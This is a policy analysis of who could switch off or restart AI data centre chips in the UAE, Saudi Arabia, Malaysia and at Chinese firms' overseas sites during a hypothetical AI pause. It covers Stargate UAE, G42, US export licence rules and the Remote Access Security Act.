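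Epoch AI's page of 18 November 2026 shows none of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts in operation and projects 200 megawatts, or 4 percent, for December. That projection could easily be wrong by several months, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is a year old and the estimate is based partly on progress at a similar site in Ajman, another emirate.

Emirati officials have given higher figures for the capacity coming online in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts, while Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that other officials have said 300. The Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of Nvidia chips had reached the country, but those chips may not have been for Stargate.

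Epoch AI's median estimate is that Stargate UAE's full gigawatt will be ready in January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 170 million by then, and Stargate UAE would have a little over 1 percent. Estimates for the full 5 gigawatts differ widely because they assume different chips. Fast Company Middle East cites a 2025 calculation by Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND that 5 gigawatts would power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents is for 2030 and allows for newer chips.

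The campus would also depend heavily on the Emirati electricity system. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that, at full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. An American operator could not easily replace a supply that large if the utilities withdrew it.

### Microsoft's data centres and its stake in G42

Microsoft's position in the UAE is simpler because it owns and runs AI chips there itself. In November 2025 it said that it had accumulated chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, a tenth of Stargate's first phase. Microsoft also announced 200 megawatts of additional capacity through Khazna, so it will rely on G42 for some of its buildings.

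Microsoft also invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42 in April 2024 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, although the US and UAE governments helped to shape it.

The US government wanted such assurances because of G42's past links with China. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), a 2022 US intelligence assessment found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 calls the allegation false and defamatory. It removed Huawei equipment from its data centres as part of the Microsoft deal.

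Microsoft could stop operating its own data centres in the UAE if the US government told it to, but it could only argue for G42 to do the same, because its one seat on G42's board does not let it give the company orders.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company that the country's sovereign wealth fund backs. A Saudi newspaper report, Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), puts its plans at more than 6 gigawatts. Its American partners have several different roles:

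- Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand more chips over five years.
- AMD and Humain plan to invest 10 billion dollars jointly in data centres that use AMD's chips.
- Amazon and Humain plan a 5-billion-dollar "AI Zone" with Amazon's servers and networks.
- xAI is the first customer for a site of about 500 megawatts.

The Saudi side appears to be in a stronger position at the xAI site than the Emirati side is at Stargate. If Humain owns and runs the chips and xAI only rents them, an American order for xAI to stop using them would free the chips for another customer. Washington could stop Amazon's servers more easily, provided Amazon keeps control of the software.

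Most of this capacity is still planned. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* puts Humain's target at about 600,000 Nvidia chips, while the US approval of November 2025 covered the equivalent of 35,000, or about 6 percent of the target.

If the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia built everything they have announced, they would have 11 gigawatts of data centre capacity. At Epoch AI's assumption of 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2030, that would be 44 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole world had in mid-2026. This would be under 3 percent of the world's stock in 2030 if that stock grew 2.5-fold a year. If growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year and the Gulf projects stayed on schedule, the two countries' share would be nearly 10 percent.

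### What the US government asked for in return

A draft of the American deal with the UAE allowed the country to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). A fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the UAE.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government would authorise a data centre only if it worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. The National (2025) quotes his examples, all American companies: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division.

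The approvals for G42 and Humain required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement does not list the requirements.

**Chinese users.** The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Separately, US guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the headquarters test for Chinese companies applies in the UAE (Mondaq). The November 2026 rule on remote access also covers Emirati data centres.

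**Investment in the United States.** The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes a stricter version, with the two sides matching each other's contributions dollar for dollar. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's one gigawatt at $37.9 billion, so matching all 5 gigawatts at that price would cost about $190 billion.

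#### The exemption of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for many of these shipments. Its rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for the UAE in general but exempts three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, though not state-owned companies;
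- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no quota for any of them and leaves in place the separate controls on dangerous uses and users. BIS announced no change to these exemptions in its summary of the November 2026 rule. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption, so American companies need a licence to bring advanced chips there.

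The exemption for government agencies is the most important part for a pause. Lutnick's condition in 2025 would have required an American-approved operator to run the Emirati state's AI chips. If an agency now buys chips directly and runs them itself, there is no American operator for the US government to instruct.

#### What is public about enforcement

US law generally keeps the terms of individual export licences confidential, so outsiders mostly rely on officials' descriptions of them. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. In March 2026 American and Emirati officials met to discuss enforcement, and the State Department afterwards tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also acknowledged that a secure computing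 environment was already operating at G42.

G42 is testing a more ambitious system, the "common operating picture". According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's clusters and gives American partners a live view of who is using American chips. If it works as the embassy describes, it would also help in a pause, because the US government could see immediately whether G42 had started its chips again. But a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, called it a voluntary framework. A company that wanted to defy an American order could disconnect it.

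BIS may also lack the staff to check the information it receives. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported in July that the agency's chief considered enforcement understaffed. BIS stopped reviewing individual shipments to G42 that same week.

### If Washington orders a stop and Abu Dhabi objects

Suppose that in 2028 the US government orders American companies to switch off their AI chips everywhere, and the UAE wants the data centres on its territory to keep running. The outcome depends on who owns the chips.

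Microsoft, acting from the United States, could stop its chips in the UAE from working within hours by suspending customers' accounts and withdrawing the access keys. Khazna could keep the electricity on, but the chips would do no work. To restart them, Abu Dhabi would have to seize the machines, erase Microsoft's software and install a replacement. This is possible because Core42 has engineers who run AI clusters. Abu Dhabi would probably get the chips without the American AI models, since Microsoft or its customers could delete or lock the models before losing access.

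If G42 owns the chips and Oracle operates them, Oracle could initially stop them in the same way. Restarting them would be much easier legally, because G42 would not need to seize anything. It could dismiss Oracle for failing to provide the service and give the work to Core42. An Emirati court might appoint an administrator to do this, as the French court did at Fruehauf-France.

| Chips in the UAE | Who could stop them for Washington | How Abu Dhabi could keep or restart them |
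|---|---|---|
| American-owned, American-operated | The company's engineers, from anywhere | Seize them and replace the software |
| G42-owned, American-operated | The operator, until G42 replaces it | End the contract and bring in Core42 |
| G42-owned and G42-operated | Only G42, if American threats persuade it | Tell G42 to carry on |
| Emirati government's own | Nobody outside the government | Carry on |

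Washington would have to use threats against G42. It could threaten to withdraw the company's access to new chips, put it on the Entity List, or freeze Emirati property in the United States, where BIS values the UAE's direct investment at over a trillion dollars. A purely commercial company would almost certainly give in, but the Emirati national security adviser controls G42, so the company's decision would in effect be the government's.

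If the draft 80–20 split of chips applied across the country, American companies would own most of the UAE's AI compute, and the US government's order would probably last. Stargate may be an exception because G42 probably owns it.

### If Abu Dhabi orders a stop and Washington objects

In the reverse case, it hardly matters whether the chips belong to Microsoft, Oracle, G42 or the armed forces. Abu Dhabi could tell its utilities to cut the power or tell Khazna to shut down the halls, and police could enter if anyone refused. Backup generators would delay the shutdown only until their fuel ran out.

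Washington could order Oracle to keep Stargate running, but Oracle could not comply without electricity. American troops are stationed nearby at Al Dhafra Air Base, but if they entered the campus without Abu Dhabi's consent, the United States would be using force against one of its defence partners to run a data centre.

American companies would have better options outside the UAE. OpenAI, for example, could move urgent work to its other cloud providers if they had room. The US government could then threaten to end future chip deliveries or punish Emirati investors. Those measures might change Abu Dhabi's mind, but Americans could not restart the site in the meantime.

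The UAE would therefore be a valuable member of a pause agreement even though it owns few of the world's chips. If it consented, the shutdown would cover all four rows of the table and not depend on how quickly G42 could replace an operator.

### The 2026 war

The war that began in February 2026 exposed these data centres to attack by Iran, a third government with no legal claim to them. After American and Israeli airstrikes on its territory, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon cloud data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times.

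In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its location near Al Dhafra, which had not been public knowledge. A data centre's location determined whether Iran could reach it, and an American company's name on it may increase the danger of attack, because Iran was looking for targets with links to the United States.

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the whole campus. The first gigawatt would probably go ahead on the original site with added protection. The other 4 gigawatts would probably be split among several sites around the country, some underground. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling, and sites inside mountains for military data. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously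 reviewed the project's details.

These changes would affect a pause as well as a war. Inspectors would have to watch several sites instead of one, and some of those sites would be hard to see from satellites. With more backup power, an operator could keep running longer after its electricity was cut off. Bunkers and air defences would make it harder for a foreign government to stop the chips by force, but they would not protect a data centre from the Emirati government, which would control the defences.

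Investment has held up fairly well despite the physical damage. Al Eqtisadiah reported in September that work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued after the builders took measures to protect their staff, and that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Humain said its plans were on schedule, but it had an incentive to say so while raising money. Daniel Benaim, a former US official for the region, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Higher insurance and protection costs may take years to affect decisions about where to build.

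### American control or Gulf leverage

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue they extend American control to computing that might otherwise have used Chinese technology. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment, accepted American monitoring and agreed to buy American chips. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, thought inspections could easily prevent diversion to China, because AI servers are too large to smuggle in a briefcase.

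This is a good argument about theft, because inspectors can count racks of servers and notice if some disappear. But a pause depends on who decides whether the remaining racks run, and the argument does not settle that.

Critics worry more about what the United States gives away. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned in May 2025 that the campus could undermine efforts to build AI in America. The requirement for matching investment answers part of this objection, since every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should bring Emirati money for another in the United States. But that money also gives Emirati funds influence over American companies. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of 20 to 30 billion dollars. A company that needs Emirati money for its next data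 centre will be reluctant to shut down the one in Abu Dhabi against the Emirati government's wishes.

The July exemption is also evidence of the host's bargaining power. BIS justified it partly by the UAE's role in the war against Iran and its importance as a military and trading partner. Washington would have to put these ties at risk to punish Abu Dhabi for restarting a data centre. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, it could not keep up its penalties against allies' companies for long.

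American control is probably stronger now than it will be in 2030, because the Gulf states have few of the chips they want. The US government is using this advantage. G42's exemption lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the company becomes American or BIS approves a new application. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

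The rule does not define what would make G42 a "U.S. company". Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, interprets the term as requiring American headquarters. Selling a majority stake might not meet that test if G42's managers stayed in Abu Dhabi. Moving the head office to the United States would do little to make the company American if Sheikh Tahnoun still chose the directors.

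If G42 were sold to American owners and put under American management, Washington could order its parent company to shut down the chips, as it could with Microsoft. But G42's engineers and buildings would still be in the UAE, and Abu Dhabi could retake control of the local business through its equivalent of a "golden power" or by decree. The sale would make it easier for Washington to order a shutdown and harder for Abu Dhabi to restart the chips, because Abu Dhabi would first have to expropriate American shareholders.

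## Malaysia's data centres and their American, Chinese and local companies

Most of Malaysia's new data centres are in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. As in the Gulf, American cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, but Chinese companies also rent chips there, often from little-known firms with unclear owners. This makes it harder to tell which government could stop which chips.

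### How Johor grew

Singapore banned new large data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built in Johor instead. American and Chinese investors also chose Malaysia because they saw it as neutral ground as their countries' technology industries separated, according to the *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) by AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies. Johor had about a dozen data centres in operation or under construction in 2022 and more than 40 by early 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

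Property consultancies disagree about how much capacity Johor has. Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 megawatts in operation, 602 under construction and 2,486 in planning in the first half of 2026 (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). JLL reported 850 megawatts completed and 1,800 under construction in April (Ong, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*). A few months of building can't explain the gap between the construction figures, so the firms probably define "under construction" differently.

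Megawatt totals also include power for ordinary servers. The best evidence on AI chips concerns a single campus in Johor Bahru, the state capital. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus held 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. The October figure is about 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Four buildings were still unfinished in April, and Epoch AI assumed the company would need six months to complete and fill them. Just over half the estimate depends on that assumption.

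Johor had at most about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, or 3 percent of the world total. This assumes that all 1,110 megawatts in Cushman & Wakefield's count held AI chips as densely as Nusajaya did. The real figure was lower, because many of Johor's data centres run websites, storage and business software.

### Who owns and runs the sites

In 2023 and 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle announced investments of about $17 billion in Malaysia. Microsoft now plans a cloud region in Johor Bahru, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

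AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data centre investment since 2021. The four American companies' announcements amount to about 17 percent of that total, which is a crude measure of their share of AI compute. The percentage is too high for today because Amazon's plans run until 2038. But hyperscalers also install their own chips in rented buildings, and an investment total may credit some of that spending to the landlord, which would understate the companies' share.

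The companies that lease out data centre space in Malaysia come from several countries. DayOne, which built the Nusajaya campus, is based in Singapore but began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre company. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, has a large site in Johor. AirTrunk, an Australian company that also operates in Johor, belongs to investors led by the American firm Blackstone. Around Kuala Lumpur and nearby Cyberjaya, older sites belong to companies such as AIMS, CSF Group and Japan's NTT, according to EdgeProp.my's *Malaysia’s data-centre footprint expands as cloud and AI investments deepen across Asean* (2025).

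Like Equinix, many of these companies rent out only space and power, so their nationality is a poor guide to who controls the chips. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown. The US government could probably have them shut down if the owner is an American hyperscaler, but not if it is a small Asian cloud company.

### ByteDance's lease from Aolani Cloud

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has one of the better documented Chinese leases. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. That is roughly 85,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of the estimate for Nusajaya. ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research outside China and for its customers around the world.

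Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani would own and operate the cluster and get its servers from the manufacturer Aivres. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025.

| Role | Company | Government with the most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Building's owner | Unclear | Malaysia |
| Chips' owner and operator | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia |
| Chips' designer | Nvidia | United States, but only over supply and support |
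| Tenant | ByteDance | China |

The financing may matter as much as these formal roles. The new cluster would cost about 2.5 billion dollars, 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had at the time. Tom's Hardware notes that it was unclear who would pay. If ByteDance paid years of rent in advance or guaranteed a loan, it might have considerable influence over Aolani without owning any of it.

Three countries' laws apply to the lease. Malaysian law covers the building, its electricity and Aolani's business there. Chinese law covers ByteDance. US export law covers the chips because they were made with American technology.

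When ByteDance and Aolani made their plan, US rules generally allowed such rentals (see "Chinese companies' AI computing outside China and Malaysia"). Since November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to deliver the chips, both because Aolani isn't American and because its customer is Chinese. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule on Chinese customers applies above 12 million TPP at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, so the planned cluster is more than 100 times the threshold.

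Aolani's older business is probably above the threshold too. At $30,000 per H100, its $100 million of hardware would be about 3,000 chips. If most of them serve ByteDance, Aolani needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The BIS rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for social media users, but the exemption would not cover general AI research.

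If Aolani carried on without a licence, BIS could cut off its supply of new chips but could not switch off the ones it already had. The Chinese government could order ByteDance to stop using them, but Aolani could then rent them to someone else. Of the three governments, only Malaysia's could make sure the chips stayed off.

#### Alibaba's chips at a YTL site

Another lease involved a Malaysian landlord, YTL. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. In a case like this, the Malaysian government could bypass the operator and tell YTL, a large company with many other businesses in the country, to cut the power to the operator's machines.

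It is sometimes unclear whether the company that owns the chips is itself Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the US government put on its Entity List in November. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and press reports describe it as Southeast Asia's largest importer. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Chinese owners controlled such a company, Beijing could give orders to the chips' owner as well as to the tenant.

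### Malaysia's permits and other powers

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or to move them through the country. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*, anyone shipping items that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods must also give the authorities 30 days' notice.

Malaysia introduced the permits under US pressure, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), but it does enforce them. Besides the shipment in that report, customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

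The permits control where chips go, but not who uses them inside Malaysia. In March 2025 Chinese engineers brought data to Malaysia to build AI models on Nvidia chips, planning to take the finished models home. After the Wall Street Journal reported this, the Malaysian government said it was verifying the account, according to Fortune (2025). The permit requirement would not have prevented the project, because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

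The permits could still be useful in a pause. An owner of idle chips would have a strong incentive to ship them to a country that had not joined, and Malaysia could refuse permission.

#### Electricity, water and approvals

Malaysia divides authority over data centres between the federal government, which regulates electricity and foreign trade, and the states, which control land and have a large say in planning. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data centre applications and has turned some down, partly because of the water and power the centres would use. The law firm Pinsent Masons also describes opposition from local communities.

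TechRepublic reports that limited grid capacity and demand for water are constraining new projects in Johor. Data centres that rent out space there had a vacancy rate of 0.7 percent, and developers had announced another 8,542 megawatts of capacity. Much of that capacity may never be built, so the announced total is a poor basis for estimating how much compute Malaysia will have in a few years.

These limits slow new projects but have little effect on data centres that are already connected. The federal government could stop those by ordering the grid operator to disconnect them.

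Cutting off its data centres would be expensive for Malaysia. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit, or about 30 billion dollars, of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. The government would struggle to attract that much again after cutting off its largest new industry.

### Promises to Washington

In October 2025 Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, in which Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining American controls. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures, so signing it did not by itself bind Malaysia. The promise is also about trade in sensitive goods, and it is hard to read as a duty to switch off chips that arrived legally.

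A few days later Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to the US commerce secretary asking for more help for Malaysia. He praised the country for tightening its controls and suggested that American officials help it screen foreign investors and identify the ultimate owners of its new data centre companies. He also wanted chip makers to try out anti-diversion software on chips going to Malaysia.

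Malaysia's reaction to the US rule of November 2026 is better evidence of how it might respond to an American pause order. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply. He asked Washington to explain the licence requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry would pass the requirements on to 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated them.

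Two weeks later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The new licence requirement exempts American companies, so he was in effect rejecting the most important part of the rule. On 6 December he called the restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

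Anwar's objection cannot secure chips for a Malaysian company, since the United States controls the supply. It would matter much more in a pause, because the chips would already be in Malaysia. His distinction between American and other companies suggests he might let the United States switch off Microsoft's machines but resist if it tried to switch off YTL's.

### The gap in the trade records

Some of the chips shipped to Malaysia may no longer be there. According to Juniewicz, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. She considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

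This interpretation is reasonable because people who break US export rules have a reason to hide their trade from Malaysian officials, who cooperate with Washington, but much less reason to hide it from Chinese ones. There is also evidence from individual cases. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*, 2026).

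But the gap could have innocent causes. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the destination the exporter declares. Malaysia is a major producer of AI servers. If a factory there legally sold servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who resold them in China, China would record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. The two customs offices may also classify the same machine differently, for example as a server in one country and computer parts in the other.

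Import values normally include freight and insurance, but this would explain only a few percent of the difference. If the gap opened only after the United States tightened its controls, ordinary trade through Hong Kong would be a weaker explanation, because that trade already existed.

The records also do not show how many of the servers contained restricted chips. If all 3.2 billion dollars had been spent on such chips, at 30,000 dollars per H100-equivalent, it would have bought about 107,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. A Malaysian order to stop would not affect any of these chips, even if they still appear in import records as Malaysia's.

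### How much each government could stop

The percentages below are rough estimates for the AI compute now installed in Malaysia.

| Order from | Share it could reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Nearly 100% | All of it is on Malaysian territory |
| United States | 17–56%, through American owners and operators | Hyperscalers' share of announced investment in Malaysia, and American operators' share of AI investment outside the United States |
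| China | Close to 0% through owners, and an unknown share through tenants | US rules have kept most advanced chips from Chinese buyers since 2023 |

The upper figure for the United States comes from Richardson and colleagues' worldwide sample. The true share in Malaysia is probably lower, because Singaporean and local companies play a larger part there than in most countries. The Nusajaya campus has 473 of the 2,055 megawatts (23 percent) that JLL expects Malaysia to have by the end of 2026, and almost certainly a larger share of the country's AI compute. The American share could therefore change by 25 percentage points or more, depending on which company owns the chips there.

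The US government could also threaten to deny other companies new chips, and some of them would probably comply, although Anwar has said he opposes such limits.

It is not known how much of Malaysia's AI compute Chinese companies rent, because the reports cover only individual leases. Bankers said in November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Chinese demand may be part of the reason, but lenders would also hesitate to finance a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers, because it too now needs a US licence for its chips.

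Even if the Chinese share were large, the chips' owners could probably replace any tenants that Beijing ordered to stop, because Johor has so little vacant space.

When Malaysia's trade ministry contacts the 117 approved projects about the US rules, it could also ask each one who owns the chips on its site and who rents them. That would provide most of the missing information.

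## Chinese companies' AI computing outside China and Malaysia

Chinese companies use AI chips in many countries besides China and Malaysia. Some run their own data centres abroad, some rent chips from a company in a third country, and some buy computing from an American cloud provider. Beijing can order a Chinese company to shut down a data centre it owns in Germany. If the company only rents chips there, Beijing can make it stop using them, but the owner can then rent them to someone else.

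### Alibaba's data centres abroad

Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* that Alibaba would open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within a year, and expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France. Alibaba wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that all the data centres in China combined have just over 24 gigawatts. Most of Alibaba's 20 gigawatts will probably be in China. If a tenth were abroad, that would be 2 gigawatts, twice the planned size of Stargate UAE.

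These data centres may not contain many advanced AI chips. Since October 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US licence to buy such chips for use in any country, so Alibaba would need one to order Nvidia's latest products for Frankfurt. Chinese-made chips are an alternative, but Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant sales of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. Huawei could install some in its own foreign data centres, though it probably has enough demand in China for all it can make.

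Beijing could shut down an Alibaba data centre in Germany through Alibaba's head office in Hangzhou, and Germany could shut it down by cutting the power. The United States has no comparable authority over Alibaba. It could threaten to put the company on the Entity List or restrict its access to American investors, but Alibaba would still decide whether to comply with its demands.

### Chips rented from companies in third countries

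TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training AI models outside China on chips owned by non-Chinese data centre operators. An executive at a Singapore-based data centre company called this an obvious choice for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and comply with export rules.

One of the largest known suppliers is the British cloud company Nscale. It has compute leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and WeChat's owner, Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s. Press reports also describe Tencent renting Nvidia chips in Japan from Datasection, a Japanese company.

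Four governments have some connection to the Indonesian chips. Indonesia can order the site to shut down, Britain can give orders to Nscale, and China can tell Tencent to stop its work. The United States can threaten to cut off Nscale's supply of new chips, though such threats are less effective during a pause.

### Accounts with American cloud providers

A Chinese company can also open an account with an American cloud provider. Press reports say ByteDance uses Nvidia chips that Oracle operates in the United States, but Oracle does not publish how many.

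This arrangement gives the US government the most control. If the chips are in the United States, it is both the host and the home state. If they are in Japan, it can still order the American provider to close the account. As in the Indonesian case, Beijing can give orders only to the customer.

| Arrangement | China could stop | Host state could stop | United States could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
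| Alibaba's own data centre in Germany | The whole site | The whole site | Nothing directly |
| Nscale's chips in Indonesia, rented by Tencent | Tencent's work | The whole site | Nothing directly |
| Oracle's chips in Japan, rented by a Chinese company | The customer's work | The whole site | Everything Oracle operates there |
| Oracle's chips in the United States, rented by a Chinese company | The customer's work | The whole site (the United States is the host) | The whole site |

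### Why US law allowed the rentals

US export law applies mainly to things that change hands or cross borders. BIS gave the opinion in 2009 that selling computing over a network was outside its rules, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. It reaffirmed this opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, BIS considered that a foreigner could use software on American servers without an export taking place, provided they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

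When BIS wrote these opinions, rented computing was a small business and few people trained AI models worth restricting. By the early 2020s the result was much harder to defend. Tencent could not buy a GB300 for a data centre in Shenzhen, but it could send its data to a GB300 in Indonesia, train a model there and download it to Shenzhen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) still described such rentals as generally permitted, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not want the computing for a prohibited purpose.

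### The Remote Access Security Act

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate remote access as it regulates exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an item that is subject to US export law and is in a different place from the user. The commerce secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

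The Act would not ban any rentals by itself. BIS would have to write rules and keep two congressional committees informed about them, but would not need their approval. Representative Baumgartner, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the debate published in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department could require a licence if a Chinese company wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre.

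Baumgartner also told the House that remote access meant access by people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill names no countries and refers only to "a foreign person", so BIS could use the power against a French or Indian developer if the secretary found a serious risk. During a pause, the power would give the government a clear basis for telling cloud providers to suspend foreign customers' training runs. It would not cover American customers, who use a large share of the same chips.

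The definition may also miss some of the behaviour that worried Congress. If the Chinese engineers who took their data to Malaysia in 2025 worked inside the data centre, they were not using the chips remotely.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

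In June 2026, two members of the House proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. A provider would have little reason to report a profitable Chinese customer.

### The Commerce Department's November rule

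In November 2026, BIS acted without the new law by regulating the chips rather than remote access to them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Tencent's chips in Indonesia amount to about 20 times that threshold. Nscale also needs a licence on a second ground, because it is a non-American company bringing chips into Indonesia.

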